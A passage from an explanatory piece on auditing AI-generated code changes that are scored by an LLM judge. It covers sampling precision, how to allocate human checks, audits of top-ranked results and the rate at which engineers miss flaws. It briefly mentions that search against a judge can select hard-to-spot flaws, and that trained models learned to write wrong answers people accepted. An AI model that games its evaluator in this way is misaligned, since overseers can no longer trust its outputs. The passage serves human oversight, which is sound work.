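The judge's scores also make the estimate more precise. With only the engineers' 400 labels, the margin of error would be about 4.9 points either way. Adding the judge's scores reduces it to about 3.5 points, because the labels are then needed only to measure the judge's mistakes. Without the judge, the engineers would have needed about 770 labels for the same precision. But if the judge disagreed with the engineers half the time, using its scores at full weight would make the estimate less precise than the engineers' labels alone. Giving the scores less weight avoids this.

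*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a similar design in which a model rates everything and people rate a sample. It also shows how to choose how many human ratings to collect, and recommends collecting more for the kinds of output where the model predicts people's ratings poorly.

Suppose half the company's changes are routine and half affect security, and the judge's verdict differs from the engineers' on 2% of the routine changes and 30% of the security ones. The estimate is most precise when the engineers divide their checks roughly in proportion to the square roots of these rates. Out of 400 checks, about 80 would go to routine changes and 320 to security changes. The company must then weight the two groups by their shares of all changes when it calculates the average.

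### Auditing what the search selects

These averages are of little use for judging the twenty changes that the judge ranks highest. A random sample of 300 from the million would almost certainly miss all twenty, and even if all of them were bad, the overall failure rate would rise by only 0.002 percentage points.

The company therefore needs a separate audit of the changes its search selects. It could run the full search on 300 past bugs and have engineers check the top result for each. If none were bad, the company could be 95% confident that the top result is bad less than about 1% of the time. This estimate would hold only for similar bugs, with the same judge, generator and search length.

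For one bug, the engineers can read all twenty changes, so sampling error is not a problem. At ten minutes each, this takes a little over three hours. The main risk is that they miss flaws. Suppose twelve of the twenty changes have a hidden flaw and an engineer misses a quarter of these flaws. On average, three bad changes would then pass, along with the eight good ones. If a second engineer independently misses flaws at the same rate, an average of 0.75 bad changes would get past both.

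The company could measure how many flaws its engineers miss by inserting known bugs, as McAleese and colleagues did. It would need many of them, because with only 40 bugs and a true miss rate of 25%, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. The inserted bugs should also resemble the flaws that a search against a judge finds, since such a search may select changes whose flaws are hard for people to see too. The models trained by Wen and colleagues similarly learned to write wrong answers that people accepted.

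One engineer could read the changes without seeing the judge's scores or a critic's comments, and the other could use both. The first would be less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes, and the second would probably find more bugs, as long as they tested the critic's claims.

The engineers could also use some of their readings to check whether the search has gone too far. Instead of the top twenty, they could read the top ten and ten drawn at random from the rest of the top 1%. If only two of the top ten were good, compared with eight of the random ten, the judge would probably be overrating the ones it scores highest, and the company should search less or retrain the judge. With so few readings, a smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

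Reading a few rejected changes would be less useful. If one in 1,000 of them is good, engineers who read five at random have only a 0.5% chance of finding a good one. They would do better to read rejected changes that two judges disagree on, or to check a few from every search and combine the results over many bugs.
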